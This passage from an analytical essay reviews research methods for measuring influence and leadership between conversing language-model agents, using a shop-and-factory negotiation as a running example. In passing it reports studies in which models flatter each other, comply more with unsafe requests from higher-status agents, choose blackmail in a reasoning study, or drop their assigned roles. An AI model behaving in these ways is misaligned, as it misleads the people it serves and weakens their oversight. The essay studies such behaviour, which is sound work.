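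Qwen and Grok are the pair listed in both orders, which allows a small consistency check. Qwen led by 0.227 in one listing and 0.264 in the other, with contractions of 9.0% and 11.7%. The agreement is reassuring, but both results probably use the same self-play end points, so an unusual self-play debate would distort both in the same way.

### How much of the movement is noise?

Average drift was 0.82, nearly twice the average pull of about 0.46, but a model's ordinary variation between topics would produce most of it. When Ko and Geiping replaced each mixed-play end point with the same model's self-play end point from a different topic, the drift was still 0.75. The new partner therefore adds only about 0.07, so the high drift doesn't show that mixed debates mostly take models somewhere new.

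Repeating the same self-play debate would give a more natural baseline, since two runs on one topic can end differently by chance. Ko and Geiping have such repeats, but they don't report how much drift or pull the repeats would produce, and they give no baseline at all for pull.

Pull can be well above zero even when neither model influences the other. If two models have identical tendencies and don't affect each other at all, every end point is a random draw from the same distribution. A mixed-play end point is then, on average, equally close to both self-play end points, so the average pull is 0.5. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, three random points also tend to be about equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The third corner is 0.87 of a side's length from the line through the other two, so the drift is about 0.87.

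The observed averages of 0.46 and 0.82 are uncomfortably close to these. The seven models seem to end in somewhat different regions, which should put the true floor for pull below 0.5, but we don't know how far below. Random points would mostly fall between the two self-play end points, so it doesn't help much that at least 98% of each model's end points did.

Dominance is more trustworthy than either pull alone, because subtracting one pull from the other removes any floor they share. But a more erratic model has a higher floor. If its self-play debate happened to end somewhere unusual, a more typical ending next time will look like movement towards its partner. This might explain part of its partners' leads over Nemotron, whose end points vary more across topics than those of any partner it met. It probably doesn't explain Haiku's leads over Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, because Haiku's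 end points vary more than theirs.

The order of averaging matters too. When Ko and Geiping averaged each model's end points over all topics before measuring anything, mean contraction rose to 44% and the direction of dominance changed in 7 of the 17 pairs. They prefer to measure topic by topic, because averaging first can cancel movements that differ between topics. But averaging first also cancels random variation, so I wouldn't put much weight on the smaller leads. Haiku's first place looks safer, since it came first in all four ways of calculating influence that they compared.

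Contraction has a different weakness. The two mixed-play end points come from the same conversation, while the two self-play end points come from separate ones. If a debate about phones in schools turns to emergencies, both final messages will probably mention emergencies, which makes them more alike even if neither model has picked up the other's habits.

### Which traits pass between models?

To see what the movement consisted of, Ko and Geiping used the same trait scores as in self-play. They defined the transfer of a trait to model B from model A as

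(B's average score with A) − (B's average score with itself).

Comments on the conversation itself spread most clearly from Haiku to its partners. The share of their argument made up of such comments was about 15 percentage points higher with Haiku than in self-play, while no other model raised its partners' share by more than 4 points.

In one debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two models had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to discuss the conversation in the same way. It may have picked up a habit, or it may only have been responding to what Haiku had said. Replacing Haiku with another model halfway through would help to distinguish these explanations, because a habit should continue after the replacement.

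Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini made their partners more flattering, by 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ko and Geiping illustrate this with a debate about school uniforms in which GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up endlessly complimenting each other, and they label the flattery as induced by Gemini. That label seems doubtful because GPT-4o mini was already about as flattering when talking to itself (0.516) as Gemini Flash Lite was (0.518).

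Which model influences the other can also depend on the feature. Haiku's partners used more bold text, referred more often to being AI systems and talked more about ending the conversation. Qwen pulled Gemini toward its own level of appreciativeness. Grok mainly made its partners less agreeable, by 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1.

These transfers happened while the debates were generally becoming friendlier. Across the debates, average agreement rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few, while direct rebuttals became less than half as common. A model that grows friendlier during a debate may be following its partner, or it may be doing what most models do in a long conversation. Comparing the model with its own self-play accounts for this general trend, as long as the self-play debate drifted in the same way.

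### Why do stances follow no single pattern?

Two agents can sound alike without agreeing. To track the agents' opinions, Ko and Geiping had them rate six statements about the topic after each turn, on the same five-point scale as in self-play.

In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral positions, whether the system prompt had made them supporters or opponents. Some GPT opponents went further and became more supportive as the debate continued. Grok remained strongly supportive, even though its messages became more like its partner's in the embedding space. Because the embedding also reflects style, two models' messages can end up close together while the models still disagree.

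The changes in stance don't necessarily show persuasion either. The prompt told each agent that it "intrinsically" believed in its assigned viewpoint, but models given no side settled on stances of their own. If a supporter's stance softens from 4.5 to 3.5, its opponent may have persuaded it, or it may have drifted from its assigned view on its own. To tell which, we could compare its final stance with the one it reaches in the same role against a copy of itself.

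### Leading or merely unresponsive?

A model can score high on dominance without changing its partner. Suppose B stays at 10 on the number line while A moves from 0 to −4. B's pull is 0 and A's is −0.4, so A's dominance is 0.4, the same as in the first example.

A low pull doesn't show that an agent leads either. The fixed concession rule from the chairs example always has a pull of 0, but whether it leads depends entirely on its partner. Its dominance is 1 against a factory agent that copies it and 0 against one that ignores it.

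Haiku seems to influence its partners as well as resist their influence. Its partners moved 0.63 of the way towards it on average, which is more than random scatter would give if the models were equally erratic, and they also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. Haiku wasn't just repeating itself, since its successive messages were less similar in meaning in mixed debates than in self-play. This is evidence of influence rather than control, because nobody gave Haiku a target to steer towards.

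Laustsen and Petersen (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, found that the size of a model's shift depended more on its own susceptibility than on the other model's persuasiveness. They gave seven open-weight models three language-understanding tasks and measured how much one exchange with a dissenting model changed the probability of each decision. Some models whose answers were almost perfectly consistent when they worked alone were among the easiest to persuade, and small models could be as persuasive as large ones. A single exchange about an answer is very different from a 20-turn debate, but the result is a good reason to test an apparent leader against several partners.

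Models of opinion change can describe resistance and influence separately. One of them, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, gives each agent a susceptibility λ between 0 and 1:

next opinion = λ × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − λ) × (starting opinion).

An agent's weights describe how much it trusts itself and each of the other agents. Suppose A starts at 0 with a susceptibility of 0, so its opinion never changes, while B starts at 10 with a susceptibility of 0.5. If B gives A's opinion a weight of 0.8 and its own 0.2, B settles at about 5.6. If B gives A no weight, B stays at 10. A's susceptibility is the same in both cases, but A influences B only in the first.

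*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted this model to conversations between different language models and found highly asymmetric influence. A simpler model without susceptibility also produced asymmetry, but spread influence more widely among the agents. Which agents appear to influence which therefore depends partly on the equation the researchers fit.

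### Counting moves in a debate

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures influence from stated positions, without embeddings or self-play. The agents debated in groups, as politicians or as people with an interest in city planning. In each round, every agent gave its position on a scale from −2 to 2 and explained it.

An agent earns credit whenever another agent moves closer to the position it held in the previous round. The credit for each move is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives to the moving agent's reasoning, so a change of mind with no good reason counts for little. Dividing each agent's credit by the total gives its share of the influence, p. The measure of influence asymmetry is then

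1 − H(p) / log₂ N,

where H(p) is the entropy of the shares and N is the number of agents. It is 0 when all agents have equal shares and 1 when a single agent has all the influence. With two agents and shares of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits and the asymmetry is 0.53.

This measure also works poorly when agents rarely change their positions. In a debate between two agents, if one never moves and the other makes a single small concession, the asymmetry is 1. If neither moves, the formula is undefined because there is no credit to divide. The measure can also credit an agent for a move it did not cause, such as when two other agents hold similar positions and only one of them persuaded the agent that moved. Pitre and colleagues report separate scores for how much agents change their positions and how often they move towards the group, which should help to identify some of these cases.

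The measure did respond to deliberate domination. When Pitre and colleagues prompted one GPT-4o agent to behave like a dictator, the evenness of influence (one minus the asymmetry) fell by 83%, while their other three process scores fell by 26% to 34%. This check is useful, but an agent told to dominate is probably much easier to detect than one that leads without being told to.

Asymmetry averaged 0.28 in groups of different models and 0.22 in groups using a single model. This fits Ko and Geiping's finding that different models influence each other unequally, but the gap is small. Asymmetry was 0.34 with three agents and 0.16 with seven, so influence seemed more evenly spread in larger groups.

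When there are few moves, asymmetry can arise by chance. Suppose two equally influential agents make four equally well-reasoned moves between them, and each move is equally likely to come from either one. All four come from the same agent an eighth of the time, and the split is three to one half the time, so the average asymmetry is about 0.22. The debates lasted at most five rounds, so a score of that size shouldn't automatically count as evidence that one agent led the other.

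To compare the measure with human judgement, annotators read 60 pairs of debates from each setting and chose the debate in each pair with better deliberation. They chose the less asymmetric debate in 70–76% of city-planning comparisons and 65–70% of political ones, depending on the models. Guessing would match their choices 50% of the time. A language model acting as judge agreed with the annotators in 58–63% of city-planning comparisons and 56–60% of political ones. With 60 pairs, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

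Some of the agreement also comes from the instructions, because Pitre and colleagues told the annotators to consider the fairness of influence. The annotators judged which debate was better overall, and nobody asked them which agent had led it. Their choices support using the measure to flag lopsided debates, but they don't show whether it identifies the right leader.

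## How much of a message can be traced to the other speaker?

Stated positions and end points leave out most of what two speakers write. If the shop's agent mentions that its storeroom is full and the factory's agent offers free storage, the shop has influenced the reply, although neither side has changed its date. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano measure this kind of influence from the words themselves, using a version of transfer entropy called semantic transfer entropy.

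### Scoring a reply twice

The flow from the shop to the factory is still what the shop's past adds to a prediction based on the factory's own past:

flow = average of [log₂ p(reply | both pasts) − log₂ p(reply | factory's past)].

A language model supplies these probabilities. It assigns each token of the reply a probability based on the transcript and the reply's earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode, and the total for the reply is the sum over its tokens.

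The model scores the reply twice, first with the whole transcript available and then with a mask that stops the reply's tokens from attending directly to the other speaker's recent messages. The masked messages stay in the transcript, so all other tokens keep their positions.

Suppose a 20-token reply takes 30 bits to encode when the scoring model is given the shop's messages and 44 bits when it isn't. The difference is 14 bits, or 0.7 bits per token, which means the shop's messages made the whole reply about 16,000 (2¹⁴) times as likely under the model. A single reply can score below zero if the shop's messages made it less likely, so only averages over many replies are very informative.

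### Three sets of conversations

For the first test, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote 3,000 dialogues between two speakers who started with opposing views. The prompt made each speaker either flexible or rigid, where rigid meant having difficulty changing established patterns when faced with new information. Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, then scored turns 6 to 20. When a flexible speaker talked to a rigid one, the flow was 0.51 bits per token from the flexible speaker and 0.45 from the rigid one. This difference is small, because if the scores were normally distributed, a random flexible speaker would outscore a random rigid one about 55% of the time.

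The listener's style had no effect of its own, although the definition of rigidity suggests that a rigid listener should take in less. This may be because a rebuttal depends on the other speaker's words as much as agreement does. For example, "The 16th is impossible" is hard to predict unless somebody has proposed the 16th. The dialogues are also weak evidence about two separate agents, because GPT-5-nano generated both sides in a single call.

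The second test used 300 real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The flow was 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 in the other direction. The flow from the persuader was larger in 98% of conversations. The imbalance was similar with two other scoring models.

The third test covered 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a kind of therapy that draws out clients' own reasons for changing. The flow from therapist to client averaged 0.76 in the 110 high-quality sessions and 1.62 in the 23 low-quality ones. Even in the high-quality sessions, the flow to the client exceeded the flow back by 0.46 on average, so Goodall and colleagues go too far in describing them as client-driven. The difference between the groups is uncertain because there were so few low-quality sessions, and it narrowly missed statistical significance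 with one of the other scoring models.

### More flow did not mean more donations

Conversations with more flow did not produce more donations, though they should have if flow measured how well persuaders steered their partners. People donated after 220 of the 300 conversations, and the correlation between flow and donation was 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the scoring model, and never statistically significant. In a regression that also included personality and age, an increase of one standard deviation in flow was associated with 3% lower odds of a donation. The 95% interval runs from about 26% lower to 27% higher, so there is no sign of an effect, but a modest one in either direction remains possible.

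How often the persuader gave practical details about donating did predict donations, with each further mention associated with about 28% higher odds. Yet conversations that included such details had about 0.4 standard deviations less flow from the persuader. The details may have helped people donate without leaving much trace in their replies, since a reply like "OK, I'll do that" could follow almost any message.

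A high flow means that one speaker's words help to predict the other's. A speaker can achieve that without getting anything it wants, so a high flow doesn't show that it controls the dialogue. If the shop's agent asks for ten different dates and the factory's agent names each date in refusing it, the flow from the shop will be high even though the shop gets no chairs.

### When two sources combine

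Ordinary replies can involve synergy. Suppose the factory offers "the 16th or the 18th", the shop answers "the later one", and the factory replies "So, the 18th". That reply can be predicted from the two earlier messages together, but not from either alone. The flow measure attributes this synergistic information to the shop because it takes the factory's own past as given. If both earlier messages had named the 18th, the information would have been redundant, or shared.

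Goodall and colleagues calculated these parts for 325 claims in student essays, each supported by two premises. On average, the premises gave 0.63 bits per token of redundant information about the claim, 0.20 and 0.19 bits of unique information respectively, and 0.32 bits of synergy. The synergy is hard to interpret. When they replaced the premises with ones from other essays, it rose to 0.51, because their formula assigns leftover predictability to synergy. Redundancy fell to 0.12, as we would expect if it reflects shared subject matter.

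### Does 1.70 against 0.05 show who led?

Some of the imbalance probably comes from the roles. Persuaders ask questions and follow a plan, while their partners answer. An answer like "Yes, twice a year" makes sense only after a question, but the persuader's next point may come from the plan regardless of the answer. An interviewer with no power over the outcome could produce the same imbalance.

Speaking order may also matter, because hiding text can itself make a model predict badly. In the essays, each premise gave about 0.8 bits per token of information about the claim when the researchers deleted the hidden text, but over 6.5 bits when they masked it. They attribute the difference to the longer sequence, and argue that transfer entropy avoids this problem because both of its scores use the same sequence. But their formulas show that the masked essay scores also come from a single sequence.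 It seems more likely that the model predicts badly because masking leaves it almost no other text to see.

This would mainly affect the second speaker's early replies. If the first speaker's words are hidden, the second speaker has no earlier message to draw on in their first reply, whereas the first speaker always has their own opening message. If persuaders usually spoke first, this would inflate their flow. The first test checked speaking order and found little effect, but it skipped the first five turns, where the problem would be worst. The analysis of the donation conversations controlled for message length and general predictability, but not for who spoke first. Hiding an equally long stretch of irrelevant text at the same point would help show how much of the 1.70 is real.

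The direction also needs checking, because the paper's regression table, as labelled, shows less flow towards the people being persuaded, which contradicts the averages. The label probably refers to the speaker whose words were hidden.

### Prediction without influence

Even a perfectly measured flow would only show prediction, and Goodall and colleagues accept that it can be interpreted as causal only under strict conditions: the statistical pattern must stay the same throughout the conversation, nothing unobserved can influence both speakers, and the scoring model must capture how their messages depend on each other.

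Suppose both system prompts mention a trade fair on 16 March. The shop's agent brings it up first, and the factory's agent mentions it in reply. A scoring model that hasn't seen the prompts will attribute the factory's mention of the fair to the shop's agent, although the factory's agent might have brought it up anyway.

The mask also doesn't block influence that has already passed into the factory's own messages, so the flow misses it. If the factory's agent repeated the shop's point about the storeroom two messages ago, that message stays unmasked as part of the factory's own past, and the scoring model processed it with the shop's words visible.

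Finally, the scoring model is different from the speaker, so it may assign a low probability to a reply that the factory's agent would have sent nine times in ten. The three scoring models showed the same main patterns but gave different numbers, so we should compare scores only when they come from the same model.

### Looking inside the model that replies

When both speakers are models with open weights, the factory's own model can score its replies, using its real system prompt and temperature. The 30 and 44 bits would then measure how likely this agent was to write the message with and without a direct view of the shop's words. We could also have it write a new reply with the shop's words masked. The shop's words could still influence the reply indirectly, and the problem with hiding text would remain.

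In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents answering questions. They ran the receiving model with a message and again with that message removed or scrambled, keeping everything else the same. In Qwen3-4B, 5.7% of messages corrected a wrong answer and 1.2% made a correct answer wrong. They then left the message out but copied in some of the internal activations it had produced. This reproduced over 96% of the changed answers in both models they checked. Activations from a different message reproduced only 41% in one model and 55% in the other, and some of those matches would occur by chance because there were only two possible answers.

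This is good evidence that the message changed the answer through those activations, but it covers only a single reply to a question, not where the conversation goes afterwards. The same internal change may also have different effects as a conversation develops. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the same change to the activations pushed a model towards "yes" with no earlier conversation and towards "no" after a long talk about chakras.

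### Replacing one message

Researchers can rerun a dialogue without access to a model's activations. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, explain why comparing finished conversations isn't enough. In their example, a researcher tells a chatbot to be rude to a therapist and to an internet troll. The therapist calms it down, while the troll insults it and the exchange gets worse. Each person helped to produce the rudeness they met, so comparing rude conversations with polite ones partly compares different kinds of people. Likewise, if the shop's agent makes threats only when the factory's agent is stubborn, threats will seem to lead to later dates.

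One definition of a message's effect is how much the outcome would differ if that message changed and the earlier conversation stayed the same. When both speakers are models, researchers can measure this directly by changing the message and rerunning the conversation from that point.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* uses this approach for pairs of agents in repeated games. In each round, both agents could send a sentence before choosing A or B. The researchers kept the history fixed, replaced the latest message, and calculated how likely the agent was to switch its choice between rounds. These are the results for Qwen 2.5.

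| What the agent read | Fall in expected switching, compared with no message |
|---|---|
| Its partner's real message | 12.9 points |
| Its own message, labelled as its partner's | 13.1 points |
| Irrelevant text, without the label | 7.4 points |
| Irrelevant text, labelled as its partner's | −8.2 points (a rise) |

How much we can trace to the other speaker depends on what we replace its message with. The real message adds 13 points compared with silence, 21 compared with irrelevant text that appears to come from the same source, and none compared with the agent's own words. Both players ran on the same model, so the last result may only show that they wrote similar messages.

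*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) makes the same point with agents that send each other internal states instead of text. On 100 maths problems, messages lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by one percentage point compared with no message. A message about a different problem lowered it by 6.2 points, and the right content restored 5.2 of those points. If the test had only removed the message, the message would have seemed to matter little.

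We could test a single message about the chairs in the same way. Suppose the shop's agent writes that another factory can deliver on 16 March. For each version below, we restart the conversation 100 times from just after that message. The dates are invented.

| What the factory's agent reads | Average agreed date (March) |
|---|---|
| The real message | 16.0 |
| The same message, reworded | 16.2 |
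| A message the factory's own model wrote in the shop's place | 16.5 |
| A message from the shop without the rival offer | 17.5 |
| No message | 17.8 |
| A message from another negotiation | 18.0 |

The real message brings the date forward by 1.8 days compared with silence. Without the rival offer, the date is 1.5 days later, so the offer seems to account for that much of the change. When the factory's own model writes for the shop, the date is only half a day later than with the real message, so only that half-day depends on having the shop's agent in particular. If dates vary between runs with a standard deviation of two days, each difference has a margin of error of about 0.55 days. The half-day could therefore be chance, and we would need about 400 runs per version to halve the margin.

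The reworded message matters because a model may react to the wording of a change as well as its meaning (*Compared to What?*, 2026). Several rewordings would show how much to expect the model's response to change when the meaning stays the same.

The replacement also has to sound like something the speaker would write. In *Thought Branches* (2025), which studied the reasoning of single models, handwritten edits had almost no effect on whether a model chose blackmail, but replacing a sentence with one the model had generated itself sometimes eliminated blackmail. The handwritten edits often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model ignored or quickly overrode them. In the chair example, we should rerun the shop's agent until it produces a message without the rival offer. That message may differ in other ways too, so we would need several.

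### Letting the rest of the conversation run

Checking only the next reply can miss most of an effect. In the repeated games, exchanging messages throughout cut the Granite model's switching by 73.5 points. But when the researchers fixed the history and removed only the latest message, Granite's expected switching barely changed. The effect probably built up over earlier rounds or came partly from Granite's own messages.

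*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a method designed for agents with a shared task. It fixes the history, samples alternative messages for one agent and measures how each affects the final result. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) applies a similar idea to bargaining. For every reply that a buyer's agent considers, a program plays out the rest of the conversation several times against a simulated seller and counts the successful deals. The researchers use these counts to train the buyer, but the difference in counts between two replies also estimates how much the choice between them matters against that seller.

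A full rerun still doesn't show how the message had its effect. The rival offer might sway the factory's agent, or it might make the shop's agent bargain harder because the shop's agent has now committed itself. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) offers a way to separate such effects. It replaces one of a model's answers with a correct or an incorrect version, and separately varies which version feeds the model's memory and which prompts the user's next question, giving four versions of the later conversation.

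We could use the same design for the chairs, removing the rival offer from the factory's copy of the conversation, the shop's copy, both or neither. If the date changes only when we remove the offer from the factory's copy, the message worked by influencing the other speaker. If it changes only when we remove the offer from the shop's copy, the shop's agent was mainly influencing itself. Only the goal test, not these reruns, measures whether the shop's agent could have got some other date if that had been its goal.

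The effects of single messages don't always add up to their combined effect, either. Suppose the shop mentions the rival offer twice. Removing either mention leaves the date at 16 March, so each seems to have no effect, but removing both moves it to the 18th. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* also describes a method called CAR, which handles this with Shapley values. These average a message's effect over every order in which the messages could be added. Each mention then gets credit for one day, though another convention could credit both days to the first.

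## Do assigned roles and goals decide who leads?

Rerunning a conversation shows which messages mattered, but it requires control of both agents. An older method, which researchers developed in the 1980s for conversations between people, needs only the transcript. It uses the type of each turn to identify who is leading.

### Who controls a question and its answer?

In *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues* (1988), Whittaker and Stenton analysed four telephone calls in which clients asked an expert for help with software. They sorted utterances into four types and used the type to decide which speaker had control.

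| Type of utterance | Who has control |
|---|---|
| Assertion, which states a fact | The speaker, unless it answers a question |
| Command, which tries to get the listener to act | The speaker |
| Question, which asks for information | The speaker, unless it directly follows the other person's question or command |
| Prompt, such as "yes" or "uh-huh" | The listener |

The exceptions exist because answers and requests to clarify a question are prompted by the other speaker. If a turn contains several utterances, only the last one counts.

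A speaker kept control for about eight turns on average. Of the 56 changes of control, 21 followed a prompt from the speaker in control, and 15 followed a repetition or summary, which also signals that the speaker has nothing to add. In the other 20, the listener took over without any signal, often to correct a fact or clear something up.

Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, applied the rules to 1,862 turns and found that control depended heavily on the task. Experts controlled 60% of turns when giving financial advice and 51% when giving software support, while instructors telling apprentices how to assemble a plastic water pump controlled 91%. Walker and Whittaker attribute the difference to who had the necessary information. An adviser needs facts that only the client has, whereas the apprentices mostly had to follow instructions. When apprentices did take control,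 it was often because the assembly had gone wrong and the instructor couldn't know. The role of expert therefore didn't guarantee control when the other person also had something to contribute.

Now suppose the shop's agent and the factory's agent exchange six messages about the chairs.

| Turn | What the agent does | Type | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's agent asks for the earliest delivery date | Question | Shop |
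| 2 | The factory's agent answers that it is 30 March | Assertion, as an answer | Shop |
| 3 | The shop's agent asks whether overtime would help | Question | Shop |
| 4 | The factory's agent answers that overtime would make it 20 March | Assertion, as an answer | Shop |
| 5 | The shop's agent replies "OK" | Prompt | Factory |
| 6 | The factory's agent tells it to confirm the 20th today | Command | Factory |

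The shop's agent confirms. It controlled the dialogue for four of the six turns but got the latest date it could accept, six days after the earliest the factory could have managed. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021) defines initiative as control over the direction of the dialogue. The shop's agent had much of that control, but both dates came from the factory's agent.

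Chu-Carroll and Brown, in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, offer a way to describe this. They separate dialogue initiative, the lead in deciding what the speakers are discussing, from task initiative, the lead in deciding what they will do. In a set of dialogues about planning rail shipments, different speakers held the two in just over a quarter of turns. An answer that names a delivery date is arguably also a proposal, which would give the factory's agent the task initiative from its first reply. But task initiative is harder to recognise. Agreement between three coders reached a kappa of 0.57 for it, compared with 0.69 for dialogue initiative. (Chu-Carroll and Brown point out that kappa is unreliable when one speaker holds the initiative nearly all the time, as happened here.)

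The 1988 rules also work poorly for the way chat models write. They count only the last utterance in a turn, and a question that follows the other speaker's question doesn't give its speaker control. If both agents end every message with a question such as "Would that work for you?", a literal reading of the rules gives control to whichever agent isn't writing, so control switches at every turn. Anyone applying the rules to language models should probably classify each sentence and ignore polite closing questions.

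### Status and style

Control rules are based on what a turn does, whereas language coordination concerns its style, specifically how far speakers shift their wording towards their partner's. Earlier research found that people do this without noticing, and that those with less power tend to do it more. If agents did the same, we could look for the leader by checking which agent adapts less.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested this with six models in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* They wrote 14 pairs of roles with unequal status, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and created several detailed characters for each. Human judges agreed that one character outranked the other in 96.5% of the pairs they saw.

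Coordination is measured using eight kinds of word that have little to do with the topic, including articles, pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions. Characters with the same role first talk to each other, which gives each role a normal rate for each kind of word. For example, pronouns might make up 1% of words when principals talk to principals and 4% when teachers talk to teachers. When a principal then talks to a teacher, the principal counts as coordinating if its rate is closer to 4% than to 1%, and the teacher if its rate is closer to 1%. A speaker's score is the number of kinds of word, out of eight, for which it coordinates.

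| Model | Lower-status speaker | Higher-status speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Phi | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The lower-status speaker always scored slightly higher, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On this evidence, we can't use coordination to tell which agent has the higher status, let alone which is leading.

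The high scores imply that the two speakers swapped styles instead of meeting in the middle, although Vijjini and colleagues interpret them as strong mutual coordination. For both speakers to count as coordinating on pronouns, the principal must be above the midpoint of 2.5% and the teacher below it, so the principal has to use more pronouns than the teacher. To both score around 7, they must have swapped styles on most of the eight word types. That would be strange behaviour, and something about the same-role conversations may have produced it. A pair that met in the middle would score about 4, so the GPT models' low scores don't show that these models adapt less.

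Pronouns gave a clearer result for some models. In human groups, leaders tend to use "we" more and "I" less. GPT-4.1 reproduced this pattern. Words like "we" made up 3.66% of what its higher-status characters wrote and 2.94% of what its lower-status characters wrote, while words like "I" made up 1.66% and 2.32%, respectively. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, the Llama models a much weaker one, and Qwen and Phi none. Some models can evidently write like a leader, but pronoun counts don't measure whether the other agent does what the leader wants.

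### Does a title make an agent more persuasive?

Vijjini and colleagues had one character try to change the other's mind, starting from two turns of an existing persuasive conversation. They varied which character had the higher status, and GPT-5 judged whether the attempt had worked. All six models were more persuasive in the higher-status role, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. Lower-status agents also complied with unsafe requests more often. With GPT-4.1, for instance, compliance was 9.8% when the request came from a higher-status agent and 6.1% when it came from a lower-status one.

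Part of the gap in persuasion could come from the judge model. It read the whole conversation, which may have shown who outranked whom. A model that defers to a head chef might also be quicker to conclude that the head chef had won the argument. Human annotators agreed with the judge's verdicts about 80% of the time. Repeating the judgement with the titles removed would help test for this bias.

Vijjini and colleagues then described the status effect in the agents' instructions and asked the agents to show a lot of it, a little or none. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with the original instructions and with the request to show none.

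| Model | Lower-status persuader | Higher-status persuader | Lower, told to show no effect | Higher, told to show no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 15.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 19.4 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

They conclude that GPT-5 is the most controllable because its gap almost disappeared, but persuasion of any kind almost disappeared too. The higher-status persuader was 16% more successful before the instruction and still about 13% more successful after it. GPT-5 seems to have responded by refusing to be persuaded by anybody rather than by ignoring rank. In the text, they describe the two smaller models as staying within one or two points of where they started, but the models' figures fell by five to seven points.

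Prompts had less effect on style. When told to show no pronoun effect, GPT-5 had a larger gap in the use of words like "we" (0.69 points) than it had with its original instructions (0.56). Prompts that asked for a little coordination sometimes produced less of it than prompts that asked for none.

A title therefore helps only slightly. If the factory told its agent that it was a senior director and the shop's agent that it was a junior buyer, we might expect the factory to win a few more arguments in every hundred. The Moltbook agents' personality files had a much larger effect on how those agents wrote.

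### Growing alike without a leader

Agents also adapt their sentence structure to each other. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) gave 17 agents different language styles and had every pair discuss what makes a day a good day. They ran the conversations once with GPT-4o and once with Llama-3-8B, so the agents in each pair had different styles but used the same model.

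They broke each sentence into grammatical rules, such as a verb followed by two noun phrases ("gave the policeman a toy"). For each rule that an agent used in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether its partner had used the rule in the first half. They then made the same check against a random speaker from another conversation. If agents adapt to their partners, the first check should find a match more often than the second.

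For GPT-4o, the odds for a rule of average frequency were about 22% higher within the same conversation, close to the 26% that the same method gave for human telephone calls. For Llama, the results table gives 66%, but the coefficient in the text implies 44%.

In a second test, Kandra and colleagues had one pair of agents hold 520 conversations and compared their grammar every 200 words. The agents' grammar grew steadily more alike, changing most near the beginning. This test is less convincing because both agents ran on the same model, and each might have been drifting from its assigned style back to the model's usual one. The first test mostly avoids that problem, since such drift would make an agent resemble speakers in other conversations too.

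Neither test shows which agent leads. Two agents could become equally similar whether each moved halfway toward the other's style or only one changed. To distinguish these cases, we would need to compare each agent's later sentences with those it writes when talking to a copy with its own style, as Ko and Geiping did for whole messages.

### When an agent loses its role

Agents don't always keep the roles they are given. In *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment with conversing agents, two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo worked on a task together. One played a user who gave instructions, and the other played an assistant who carried them out. Sometimes the assistant began giving instructions and the user followed them.

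Li and colleagues called this role flipping. They put "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" in the assistant's prompt, advised against letting it ask questions, and had the program end the conversation if the assistant gave an instruction. Under the 1988 rules, a flip is a change of control, because a command gives control to whoever issues it.

*Under the Surface* (2024) looked for flips in such conversations by searching for labels. The user's messages were supposed to contain the word "Instruction" and the assistant's the word "Solution", so a message with only the wrong label counted as a flip. This method is quick but can easily miss flips. For example, it would not count an assistant message that said "Solution: first, you should send me the data", even though the assistant was telling the user what to do.

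GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but newer models have a related problem. In *Echoing*, a study from the software company Salesforce, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents deal with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Each agent had private goals and its own tools. An agent was echoing if it dropped its own identity and took on its partner's. In one conversation, a customer's agent started writing as if it were the hotel and proposed a package, and the hotel's agent accepted without pointing out the mistake. The shop's agent would be echoing if it wrote, "We can offer you delivery on 30 March."

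The study covered more than 2,500 conversations, with 22 configurations of the customer's agent and three of the seller's. GPT-4o labeled which conversations contained echoing, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150. The rate of echoing depended greatly on the customer agent's model.

| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the goods |
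| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the goods |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9% on average |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% on average |
| GPT-4o | 17% for supplies, 25% for hotels, 58% for cars |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the goods |

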